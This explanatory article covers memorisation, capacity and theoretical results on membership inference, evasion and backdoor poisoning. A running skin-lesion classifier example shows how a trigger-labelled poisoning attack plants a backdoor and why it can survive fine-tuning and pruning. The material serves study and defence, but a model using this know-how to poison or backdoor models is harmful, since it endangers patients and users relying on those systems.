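# Memorisation and backdoor persistence in trained machine learning models

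## What memorisation, confidence and capacity mean, and the three attacks

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by working through examples. It is meant to pick up what the examples have in common, but it also leaves traces of individual examples in the model. Security researchers connect those traces with three weaknesses. In membership inference, someone works out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. In an evasion attack, someone makes a small change to an input so that the model gets it wrong. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later activates with a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Writers often cite memorisation, over-confidence and excess capacity as explanations, but they use at least two of those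 terms in several incompatible ways.

### A small classifier

A skin clinic might have 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, which a dermatologist has labelled "mole", "wart" or "melanoma", and want a program that correctly labels new ones. Such a program is called a classifier. In this example it is a neural network, a stack of layers of simple arithmetic that turns pixel values into a score for each label. The numbers used in that arithmetic, called parameters, start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. Training goes through the photographs many times, and after each small batch it shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the scores for that batch.

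Training measures improvement with a number called the loss, where lower is better. To calculate it, the softmax function first turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for mole, wart and melanoma become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to an answer, usually its top answer, which here is 0.84. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The loss is 0.17 if the lesion is a mole and 2.17 if it is a wart. A correct answer still carries some loss, and raising the confidence from 0.84 to 0.99 would cut it from 0.17 to 0.01. So training keeps raising confidence on photographs that the classifier already labels correctly.

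Whether to trust the 0.84 depends on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A perfectly calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence. A model is over-confident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and under-confident when it is lower. One model can be both, at different levels of confidence (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). Suppose the clinic tries 1,000 new photographs. On 600 of them, the classifier's average confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.85, so it is over-confident. On the other 400, its average confidence is 0.60 and its accuracy is 0.65, so it is under-confident. A common summary, the expected calibration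 error, averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a single prediction cannot be miscalibrated. It also depends on which set is used. A network that labels all its training photographs correctly at confidence 0.99 is almost perfectly calibrated on them, but it may be badly over-confident on photographs of next month's patients.

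### Overfitting and memorisation

Overfitting is the gap between a model's average performance on its training data and on new data from the same source. If the clinic's classifier gets 99% of its training photographs right and 88% of new ones, the gap is 11 percentage points. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of how defences against one risk affect other risks, define the gap in terms of loss and then switch to accuracy for convenience. The two measures can give different gaps because loss also depends on the model's confidence. A model can be equally accurate on training and new photographs and still have a much lower loss on the training ones.

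Memorisation concerns one example at a time. The definition most of this literature relies on comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Take a training algorithm *A*, a dataset *S*, and the *i*-th example in it, with input *x<sub>i</sub>* and label *y<sub>i</sub>*. Then

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

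where *h* is the trained model and *S* \ *i* is the dataset without that example. The probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the random starting parameters. So the clinic trains its classifier many times with Mrs Jansen's photograph in the data, and many times without it. If 95% of the first batch of models label her photograph correctly and 20% of the second batch do, the memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. A photograph of an ordinary mole might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because thousands of similar moles teach the same lesson. Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold for calling a label memorised. The score can be negative, though for practical algorithms Feldman does not expect that.

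The score describes a training algorithm and a dataset rather than a single trained model, so measuring it requires many training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that measuring it directly for 50,000 examples, with a standard deviation below 0.1, would take millions of runs. They instead train a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compare, for each example, the models trained with it and the models trained without it. Each run then contributes to the estimate for every example, but the result describes training on a somewhat smaller dataset.

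Many papers use "memorisation" to mean something else. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain in *Memorization in deep learning* that many authors use it as a synonym for learning or fitting. One definition in their survey, "exact memorization", is how often a language model correctly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of its training text. They rightly object that this is simply accuracy, since a model can complete "two plus two equals" without having stored any particular sentence. Under another definition, a model has memorised a string if someone can get the model to output it and it appears in at most *k* training examples. A third, counterfactual memorisation, still compares models trained with and without an example, but replaces correct labelling with another measure of performance, such as the share of tokens predicted correctly, so that it can be used for language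 models.

Differential privacy puts a ceiling on the same kind of comparison. It is a guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the distribution of trained models by at most a set amount. In symbols, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *O* of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O]+\delta$$

with smaller ε and δ giving a stronger guarantee. Let *O* be the set of models that label Mrs Jansen's photograph correctly. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding her photograph could raise the 20% to about 22% at most, and a jump to 95% is impossible. In practice developers get the guarantee by adding carefully calculated noise to the updates during training.

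### Where the two come apart

Duddu and colleagues built four toy cases to show that overfitting and memorisation can occur separately. They generated artificial points in two classes, trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and computed both the gap and the average memorisation score. In the simplest case, a straight line separated the classes by a wide margin in both the training and test sets. Both measures were zero, since removing any one point barely moved the boundary. To produce overfitting alone, they added noise only to the test points, so that some crossed the boundary. To produce memorisation alone, they added noise only to the training points, which brought the two classes close together, and kept the test points separable. The network then classified the test points correctly, but whether it correctly classified a training point near the boundary often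 depended on whether that point was in the training data. Adding noise to both sets produced both overfitting and memorisation.

These cases depend heavily on where the noise was added. Feldman proved that memorisation, averaged over all examples and over random draws of the dataset, equals the expected gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on fresh examples from the same source. (Accuracy on fresh examples is measured for models trained on one example fewer, which hardly matters in practice.) The two one-sided cases fall outside this result only because their test points come from a different source than their training points. By the definition of overfitting given above, the second case is really a change in the data between training and testing.

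A difference remains even when the source is the same, because the gap is an average and doesn't show how memorisation is spread. Suppose one version of the clinic's classifier has a score of 0.9 on 500 of its 10,000 photographs and zero on the rest, while another has a score of 0.045 on every photograph. Both average 0.045, so both should show a gap of about 4.5 points. The gap wouldn't show that the first version memorised the photographs of 500 patients much more strongly than the second did.

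### Three senses of capacity

Capacity is how much a model can fit or store. The easiest proxy is the number of parameters, which anyone can read off a model's description. Duddu and colleagues use it, as does much of the security literature, but it doesn't account for what training can do with those parameters.

A second sense is the ability to fit arbitrary labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) tests this by training a network once on the real data and once on a copy with random labels. The random labels follow no general pattern, so the network can fit them only by storing them one by one. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) use this kind of test to measure capacity in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* They train a network on a small sample. If it reaches 100% accuracy on that sample, they start again with new random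 parameters and a larger sample, and repeat until the network can no longer fit everything. Its capacity is the size of the largest sample it fitted perfectly. They also check that each run has reached a minimum of the loss, so that they don't mistake a run that stopped too early for a network that is too small.

Capacity in this sense depends on the network's size and architecture, the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) and the data, so two networks with the same parameter count can have different capacities. Only a test with random labels isolates storage, because with real labels a network can fit many examples by finding the pattern.

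The third sense of memorisation is the number of bits stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure it by compression. A record of 100 coin flips takes 100 bits to write down. If a trained model assigns that exact sequence a probability of 2<sup>−30</sup>, someone who has the model needs only 30 bits to specify it, and the model accounts for the other 70. The model's capacity is the total number of bits it accounts for across a dataset of random sequences, once enlarging the dataset no longer increases that total. For ordinary text, they also subtract what general knowledge of the language would predict, using a larger model trained on much more text to approximate that knowledge. Memorisation in bits can therefore be measured for a given record on a finished model, whereas Feldman's score requires retraining.

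Larger models hold more bits, but the number of bits per parameter seems to depend on the set-up. Morris and colleagues put it at about 3.6 for GPT-style language models, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts it at about 0.8 for a different family of networks and random labels.

### What each attacker can do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker controls and knows. An attacker with "white-box" access knows the model's internals, while one with "black-box" access can only send inputs and read outputs.

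Membership inference happens after training and can work with black-box access. The attacker already has a record, such as a photograph of a patient's lesion, and wants to know whether it was a member (in the training data) or a non-member. The crudest method is to submit the photograph and answer "member" if the confidence on the correct label is above some threshold. But an easy photograph gets high confidence whether or not it was in the training data. A more careful attacker trains reference models, also known as shadow models, on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's outputs are more like the target model's.

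Scoring an attack requires two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members flagged by mistake. Overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and it flags 50 members and one non-member. Its accuracy is about 52%, barely better than random guessing, yet 50 of the 51 patients it flags are members. This is why it is useful to measure the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

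Evasion also comes after training, and the attacker needs no contact with the training data. What the attacker controls is the input. Starting from a photograph *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a fixed budget ε, that makes the model's loss as high as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The result *x* + δ is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong. (This ε limits the size of the change to an image and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.) With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel and use that gradient to choose δ. With black-box access, the attacker can probe the model with many queries, or prepare the change on a substitute model, in which case it may also work on the target model. Researchers measure the share of inputs that the attack makes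 the model get wrong within the budget, or the model's accuracy under attack. A score means little without the budget and the strength of the search, since a weak search can make a fragile model look robust.

A backdoor attacker usually has to control both the training data and the test data. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature with this requirement. During training, the attacker adds poisoned examples, perhaps 100 photographs of melanomas with a small blue dot in the corner, all labelled "mole". The network learns that the dot means "mole". Later, anyone who puts a blue dot on a photograph of a melanoma can get it classified as a harmless mole. Photographs without the dot get their usual labels, so the clinic notices nothing. In a harder variant, the attacker can alter only the images, not the labels. An attacker who supplies the training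 code or the finished model can plant a backdoor more directly.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. A fair count excludes photographs that show moles, since the classifier would label those as moles even without the trigger. Accuracy on clean photographs should be reported as well, because a backdoor that severely reduces it will soon be noticed.

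Most users change the models they receive. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on less and more specific data, as when the clinic adapts a general image model to its own photographs. Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers, often to make a model smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Vassilev and colleagues list both among the ways to repair a model after a backdoor is found. A backdoor's persistence is how well it still works after fine-tuning or pruning.

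### Two questions

It is unclear whether memorisation is a common cause of the three weaknesses. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie the way defences and many different risks interact, while Wei and colleagues see no obvious link between memorisation and adversarial attacks. On the definitions alone, memorisation is closest to membership inference, since both involve comparing a model trained with a record to one trained without it, but the match is imperfect. If adding a photograph to the training data raises the model's confidence in the correct label from 0.70 to 0.99, the model labels it correctly both times and the memorisation score is zero, but an attacker could still use the difference in confidence.

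Backdoors fit this definition of memorisation less well. If one of the 100 blue-dot photographs is removed, the model still learns the same rule from the other 99, so each photograph may score close to zero even though the group determines the behaviour. In an evasion attack, the input is normally not a training record, so memorisation could matter only indirectly, by affecting the model's decision boundaries.

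The second question is whether greater capacity makes each weakness worse. A larger network can store more individual records, but it may also learn the general pattern better and so rely less on storing them. The definitions do not determine which effect is larger. It is also hard to isolate the effect of capacity by comparing released models, because the larger one has often been trained on more data and for longer.

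## What has been proved about memorisation and spare capacity

Theorems link each of the three weaknesses to memorisation, spare capacity, or both. They all describe simplified learners, so how far they apply to a real network depends on which simplifying assumptions don't hold for it.

### Overfitting is enough for a membership attack

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define membership inference as a game. A trainer fits a model to *n* records, then flips a coin to decide whether the attacker receives a random record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so blind guessing scores 0 and a flawless attack scores 1.

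Their simplest attacker needs to know only that the loss never exceeds some number *B*. This attacker works out the model's loss ℓ on the record and answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/*B*. The chance of that answer is therefore the average loss on fresh records divided by *B* if the record is fresh, and the average loss on training records divided by *B* if it is a member. The difference between the two is the advantage:

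$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{fresh}}[\ell]}{B}-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell]}{B}=\frac{\text{generalisation gap}}{B}$$

where the generalisation gap is overfitting measured in loss.

In the skin clinic example, a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right label has a loss of 0, so *B* = 1 and the attacker answers "member" whenever the label is right. The classifier labels 99% of its training photographs and 88% of new ones correctly, so the attacker flags 99% of members and 88% of non-members, an advantage of 11 percentage points. The attack is poor in practice because, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it flags 990 members and 880 non-members, so only 53% of the flagged patients are members.

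Average memorisation is also 11 points because, by Feldman's theorem, it equals the expected accuracy gap. For this attack, membership advantage therefore equals average memorisation, apart from the one example by which the training sets differ. This is the tightest link between memorisation and any of the three weaknesses, but it holds only on average and only for a crude attack.

The theorem covers any kind of model, but only if the loss has an upper limit, and cross-entropy has none. A network that gives the correct label a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, and a lower probability would give a higher loss. An attacker can get round this by capping the loss at, say, 14. If the clinic's average loss were then 0.05 on training photographs and 0.45 on new ones, the advantage would be 0.40/14, or about 3 percentage points. The best possible attack does at least as well as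 either version.

Yeom and colleagues also treat regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label. They assume its errors follow a normal distribution, with one spread on training records and another on fresh ones. The attacker answers "member" when the error is small enough to be more likely for a training record than for a fresh one. If the spread is twice as large on fresh records, the cut-off is 1.36 times the training spread, which flags 83% of members and 50% of non-members, an advantage of 0.32. If the spreads are equal, the advantage is zero.

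So overfitting is sufficient for some leakage, but it is not necessary, because members and non-members can have the same average loss but different distributions of losses. For example, a model's loss could be exactly 0.1 on every member, but 0 on half of the non-members and 0.2 on the other half. The gap between the average losses is then zero, yet the loss reveals membership every time.

Yeom and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can make a model reveal which records it was trained on while barely changing its generalisation gap. For each training record, the trainer uses a secret key to generate a random-looking input and label, and trains the model to give that label to that input. To check a record, an accomplice with the key computes the same input and looks at the model's answer. With ten keys and two possible labels, a record that wasn't in the training set passes all ten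 checks by luck about once in a thousand times. The generalisation gap barely changes because ordinary inputs almost never coincide with the secret ones. When Yeom and colleagues trained deep image networks this way, the accomplice could recover membership and the networks lost very little accuracy.

This construction resembles a backdoor, with the spare capacity storing secret answers. It shows that a small generalisation gap doesn't guarantee privacy. Differential privacy, by contrast, caps every attacker's advantage at *e*<sup>ε</sup> − 1. The construction doesn't show that honest training leaks in the same way.

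### What an exact fit gives away

Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, consider the best attack possible rather than a particular one. They define the security of a training procedure as 1 when no attack beats giving the same answer every time, and 0 when the best attack is always right. Suppose training brings the loss on a training record down to ε or less with probability at least 1 − α. If members and non-members are equally common and both kinds of error count equally, then

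$$\text{security}\le\alpha+\Pr[\text{loss on a fresh record}\le\varepsilon]$$

The attack behind this bound classifies a record as a member whenever the model's loss on it is at most ε. It misses at most a fraction α of members, and it misclassifies a non-member only when the model's loss on that record is also at most ε.

Such a coincidence becomes very rare when the label is a continuous quantity, such as the thickness of a melanoma in millimetres. A model that matches every training patient to six decimal places will hardly ever match a new patient so closely. Aubinais and colleagues prove that in this case security tends to zero as the training loss does. In their simulation, a network learned a sine function, and after about 2,500 training steps its loss was below one millionth on all the training records and on almost none of the new ones.

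In linear regression, the model has one weight for each input variable, so the number of variables sets its capacity. When there are more variables than records and the labels contain continuous noise, the model can fit every record exactly and its security is zero. If the number of variables stays fixed while the number of records grows, security approaches 1. Security here depends on the ratio of capacity to data, so adding records can undo the harm of a large model.

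Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022) prove in *Parameters or Privacy* that, for linear regression on normally distributed data, once a model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, adding more makes it more vulnerable to membership inference. They also find that ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights normally used against overfitting, increases the vulnerability of such models.

The theorem assumes continuous labels, which classifiers don't have. The clinic has only three labels, and the network may label a new photograph of an ordinary mole correctly with a loss close to zero, so the second term of the bound stays large. Aubinais and colleagues extend their theorem to classification in only one narrow case, a two-layer network trained to convergence on inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in a million dimensions, their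 condition allows fewer than 100 training records.

### Why rare cases have to be memorised

A developer might hope to train away memorisation and lose nothing. Feldman proves that for some kinds of data this is impossible. In his model, the data consist of many small groups, such as a rare kind of lesion photographed in poor light. The learner doesn't know how common each group is, and it cannot predict a group's label until it has seen an example. Then

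$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\times(\text{number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong})$$

where τ<sub>1</sub> is the expected true frequency of a group that has turned up exactly once in the training data.

Failing to memorise examples that are the only one of their group can raise a model's error considerably. Suppose there are 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17%, or 8,500, are the only one of their group, and τ<sub>1</sub> is about 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common labels, a model that guesses on those 8,500 examples gets nine in ten wrong. This raises its error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error, which is about 15%.

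A learning algorithm cannot memorise only the useful examples, because it has no way to identify them. A kind of lesion that appears in one of 10,000 training photographs might affect one patient in 10,000 or one in 10 million. Memorising the photograph helps future patients in the first case and almost nobody in the second, but one photograph is not enough to distinguish the cases. If no groups have frequencies close to one in *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, leaving once-seen examples unfitted adds negligible error on new data.

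Feldman extends the argument to wrong labels. If a rare lesion has been photographed only once, and its label is still more likely to be right than any other, the most accurate policy is to fit that label. Some of the labels fitted under this policy will be wrong.

In this model, accuracy and privacy conflict most for patients with unusual lesions. The result applies less strongly to a real network if the network can infer more about rare groups from common ones. For example, a network that has already learned from millions of other images may label an unfamiliar lesion correctly without an example, so memorising one is less necessary. The theorem also requires that fitting one photograph improves predictions for the rest of its group. Feldman proves this for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions and explains why it should hold for nearest-neighbour methods, but he only argues that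 it is likely for deep networks.

### Room for a backdoor

A model can learn a backdoor only if it has spare capacity for a rule unrelated to the task. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, formalise this for problems with two labels. In their setup, the learner picks, from a fixed family of classifiers, one that makes no mistakes on the training data. The attacker takes inputs of one class, adds a trigger that doesn't change their true label, and labels them as the other class.

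They define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate regions of the input space that the family can label in every possible combination while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data. Clean data must have probability zero of landing in these regions, since some of the combinations would otherwise mislabel it. Unlike the senses of capacity introduced earlier, this one counts only what is left over once the classifier has learned its task. It also isn't memorisation in Feldman's sense, since it doesn't refer to any training example.

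In a small example, each input has three coordinates. On clean data, *x*<sub>1</sub> lies between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, *x*<sub>2</sub> lies between −1 and 1, and *x*<sub>3</sub> is always 0. The label is the sign of *x*<sub>1</sub>. The classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates, so weights of (1, 0, 0) would classify all clean data correctly. The attacker's trigger adds 1 to *x*<sub>3</sub>, and the poisoned examples are negative examples with the trigger added and the label changed to "positive". Suppose training on the mixture of clean and poisoned data produces the weights (1, 0, 3), so that the score is *x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>3</sub>.

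| Input | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>3</sub> | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 | positive |
| Clean negative | −2 to −1 | 0 | −2 to −1 | negative |
| Triggered positive | 1 to 2 | 1 | 4 to 5 | positive |
| Triggered negative | −2 to −1 | 1 | 1 to 2 | positive (wrong) |

The third weight leaves clean accuracy at 100% but causes every negative example with the trigger to be classified as positive. This is possible because the clean data do not use the third dimension. Manoj and Blum show that, for linear classifiers in *d* dimensions whose clean data occupy only *s* of them, the memorisation capacity is at least *d* − *s*, which here is 3 − 2 = 1.

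An attack is possible if and only if the capacity is at least one, counting only regions that a permitted trigger can reach. If the capacity is *k*, an attacker can plant *k* backdoors at once. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine capacity. For example, a linear classifier with a thousand weights has zero capacity if clean data fill a solid convex region around the origin in all thousand dimensions, because any change to the rule would mislabel some clean input.

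### How many poisoned examples, and which trigger

If the capacity is there, the number of poisoned examples that the attacker needs is of the order of

$$m\approx\frac{\mathrm{VC}+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and VC is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For the three-weight classifier VC is 3, so with ε and δ both at 0.05 the formula gives about 120, times a constant that the theorem leaves open.

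The formula does not include the amount of clean data. The learner has to fit every training example, including the poisoned ones, and a classifier from a limited family that gives the attacker's label to enough random triggered examples will also give it to most new ones. So 120 poisoned examples would work as well among a million clean ones (0.012% of the data) as among 10,000 (1.2%). Experiments on language models have since found that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant in practice too.

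The premise that the learner makes no mistakes on the training data does not hold in real training. A network that sees each example only once may never fit 120 unusual examples in a million. Manoj and Blum also point out that arguments from VC dimension do not explain how neural networks generalise, so we cannot use the formula to calculate a value for a real network.

The attacker may not need to know where the unused dimensions are. For linear classifiers, Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works as a trigger with high probability, provided that *d* is at least of the order of *s* ln(*s*/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest clean input. In three dimensions, a random direction would usually disturb *x*<sub>1</sub> as well. If each input instead had 10,000 coordinates and clean data still used only two, a random trigger of length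 1 would typically have a component of length only about 0.014 in the plane of the clean data, and almost all of the trigger would lie in unused directions.

### When the poison does not fit

Manoj and Blum also give a condition under which the learner cannot fit the poisoned data. Under this condition, every training score must have the right sign and a size of at least 1, and the weight vector's length (its norm) must be at most 1/γ. In the example, the nearest clean inputs are 1 away from the boundary, so γ = 1 and the norm can be at most 1.

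Clean inputs at *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>1</sub> = −1 require a first weight of at least 1. That reaches the norm limit, so the weights must be (1, 0, 0), and the poisoned examples keep their negative scores. Fitting a poisoned example with *x*<sub>1</sub> = −2 would require a third weight of at least 3, which would raise the norm to at least √10, or about 3.2.

The general proof is short. Let *w* be the weights, *x* a negative input and *t* the trigger. The learner needs a score of −1 or lower on *x* and 1 or higher on *x* + *t*, so

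$$1\le w\cdot(x+t)=w\cdot x+w\cdot t\le -1+\|w\|\,\|t\|$$

The trigger must therefore be at least 2/‖*w*‖ long, which is at least 2γ because of the cap on the norm. The theorem considers triggers no longer than γ, so they cannot work.

The cap rules out the backdoor only in combination with the required score. Dividing (1, 0, 3) by its norm gives weights of about (0.32, 0, 0.95), which satisfy the cap and still flip every triggered negative, with scores between 0.32 and 0.63. They are excluded only because all the training scores, on clean and poisoned examples alike, are now smaller than 1 in size. The learner also has to know the clean margin in advance, since it cannot measure this on data that may contain poison. Ordinary network training imposes no such cap. Oddly, restricting the weights helps rule out this backdoor but makes membership inference easier in the ridge regression result.

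A learner that knows which triggers are possible can also use adversarial training, which means training on the worst permitted change to each example. In the three-dimensional case, this requires every clean negative to stay negative when the trigger is added, but fitting the poisoned examples requires classifying triggered negatives as positive. The learner cannot do both, and the remaining loss is a sign that the data may be corrupted. Manoj and Blum prove that with enough data such a learner either obtains a classifier that resists the backdoor or correctly rejects the training set as corrupted. The proof assumes that the learner can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss, which may take too much computation even for fairly simple families of classifiers.

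### Fine-tuning and pruning the three weights

The same example shows why a backdoor can survive later changes to the model. Suppose the clinic's engineers fine-tune the classifier on clean data only, using the hinge loss, which is zero once a score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. When a score falls short, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the matching input coordinate:

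$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_3}=-y\,x_3=0$$

where *y* is the label, +1 or −1. On clean data *x*<sub>3</sub> is always 0, so the third weight stays at 3 however long the fine-tuning lasts. In fact no weight moves at all, as the clean scores are already good enough.

Cross-entropy also sends no gradient to the third weight, but it keeps rewarding higher confidence on clean data, so the first weight grows. The trigger flips a negative input only while the size of *x*<sub>1</sub> is below 3/*w*<sub>1</sub>. Once the first weight reaches 2, the trigger fails on inputs with *x*<sub>1</sub> below −1.5. From 3 onwards it fails on all negative inputs, because the ordinary rule outweighs the backdoor weight, which is still there.

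Weight decay does shrink the third weight, because it reduces every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step multiplies the weight by 0.9999. The clean data keep the first weight close to 1, but the third falls below 2 after about 4,100 steps, when the trigger starts to fail, and below 1 after about 11,000, when the trigger stops working altogether. A short round of fine-tuning would end well before then.

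Pruning can help or harm, depending on how the engineers choose what to remove. If they start with the smallest weights, removing the second changes nothing, but then removing the first leaves (0, 0, 3). This classifier can no longer classify clean inputs correctly, yet it still responds to the trigger. If they prune the inputs that are inactive on clean data, they remove only *x*<sub>3</sub>. The weights become (1, 0, 0), which removes the backdoor and keeps clean accuracy at 100%.

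This example is simpler than a real network. If clean values of *x*<sub>3</sub> varied between −0.1 and 0.1, some clean scores would fall below 1, and fine-tuning would reduce the third weight. In a deep network, the same neuron may respond both to the trigger and to something useful, so that it is active on clean data and removing it reduces accuracy. Both effects depend on the network and the trigger, so the example shows how a backdoor can persist but not how often one will.

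### Wrong labels and evasion

The third weight also makes the classifier easier to evade, even for someone who doesn't know about the trigger. With weights (1, 0, 0), it takes a change of length 1 to push an input at *x*<sub>1</sub> = −1 across the boundary. With (1, 0, 3), a change of length 0.32 in the right direction is enough, because fitting mislabelled data has tilted the boundary towards the clean inputs.

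Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) prove in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that something similar happens without an attacker, when some training labels are wrong. Benign overfitting is the finding that a model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still be accurate on new data. They study adversarial risk, the share of inputs that an attacker can make the model mislabel with a change within the budget. Their theorem assumes that much of the data falls into a limited number of small balls, each containing a reasonable share of the data and only one true class.

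Suppose the clinic's photographs fell into 100 equally common balls that together cover 90% of the data, and that 1% of labels were wrong at random. About 84,000 training photographs would give a 95% chance that every ball contained at least one mislabelled photograph. A model that fits all its training labels gives the wrong answer for that photograph, which is at most one ball's width from any other in the ball. An attacker who can alter photographs by that distance could then succeed on at least 90% of new ones. The model might still label almost all unaltered photographs correctly. A wrong label surrounded by right ones is also a clear case of memorisation in Feldman's sense, because no model would predict it from the rest of the data.

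Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), two standard datasets. But they don't think wrong labels are the only cause of evasion. They construct a problem with no wrong labels in which every straight boundary that fits the data is open to attack, while a more intricate boundary is not. In another of their constructions, extra capacity makes classifiers vulnerable. One family of classifiers cannot fit the wrong labels, and its best member is both accurate and robust. A second family can fit them, and any member that does has an adversarial risk of at least 10%.

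It is unclear whether real images fall into such single-class balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, drop this assumption. For any data confined to a bounded region, they prove that a model which fits all its training labels has an adversarial risk of at least one quarter once the number of training examples reaches

$$m\ge\frac{8N}{\eta}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

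where η is the rate of random label errors, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and *N* is the number of balls, each with a radius of half the attacker's budget, that it takes to cover the region. The proof holds for every kind of model and every way of training it.

The drawback of this generality is that *N* grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need about 10<sup>784</sup> training images with a budget of 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet experiments show the effect of wrong labels with 50,000 images.

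They also prove that no equally general theorem could be much stronger. For data spread evenly over a sphere in *d* dimensions, they show that a classifier can fit all the labels of as many as 1.01<sup>*d*</sup> training examples, including the wrong labels, and still have almost no adversarial risk. For *d* = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 19 trillion examples. Points on such a sphere are so far apart that the classifier can confine each wrong answer to a tiny region around the mislabelled example, which an attacker starting from a typical input cannot reach.

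Memorising wrong labels does not by itself make a model fragile at realistic sample sizes. The fragility seen in experiments must also depend on the kind of function that training tends to choose, or on some structure in the data. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) supports this reading by proving that, in its setting, fitting noise can make adversarial risk explode even though the true function is robust. In experiments by Paleka and Sanyal, mistakes by human labellers harmed robustness less than the same rate of random errors, so theorems about random errors may overstate the danger from human ones.

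### Smooth fits need more parameters

None of this implies that a smaller network would be safer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a result that points the other way. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the fastest rate at which the model's output can change as its input moves. A change of length ε can then alter the output by at most *L*ε, so a low constant protects against evasion. For *n* noisy training examples in *d* dimensions and a model with *p* parameters, they show that any model which fits the data more closely than the noise level must have

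$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

About *n* parameters are generally enough to fit *n* labels, but a smooth fit takes about *n* × *d*, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. For 50,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, those figures are 50,000 and 39 million. With 50,000 parameters, the lower bound on *L*, the model's maximum steepness, is √784 = 28. If the outputs run from −1 to 1 and the inputs have a length of about 1, a model that steep could in principle go from one extreme output to the other over an input distance of 0.07. With 39 million parameters, the bound is about 1, and a model could be smooth enough to prevent this.

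This is compatible with the theorem of Paleka and Sanyal. Their bound applies to models of any size, but only when the data are dense enough for wrongly labelled examples to lie close to most inputs. Where the data are sparser, a smooth fit may exist, but Bubeck and Sellke show that a small model cannot provide it. More capacity can therefore help against evasion. However, it makes membership inference easier in the theorems on linear regression, and spare capacity makes backdoors possible.

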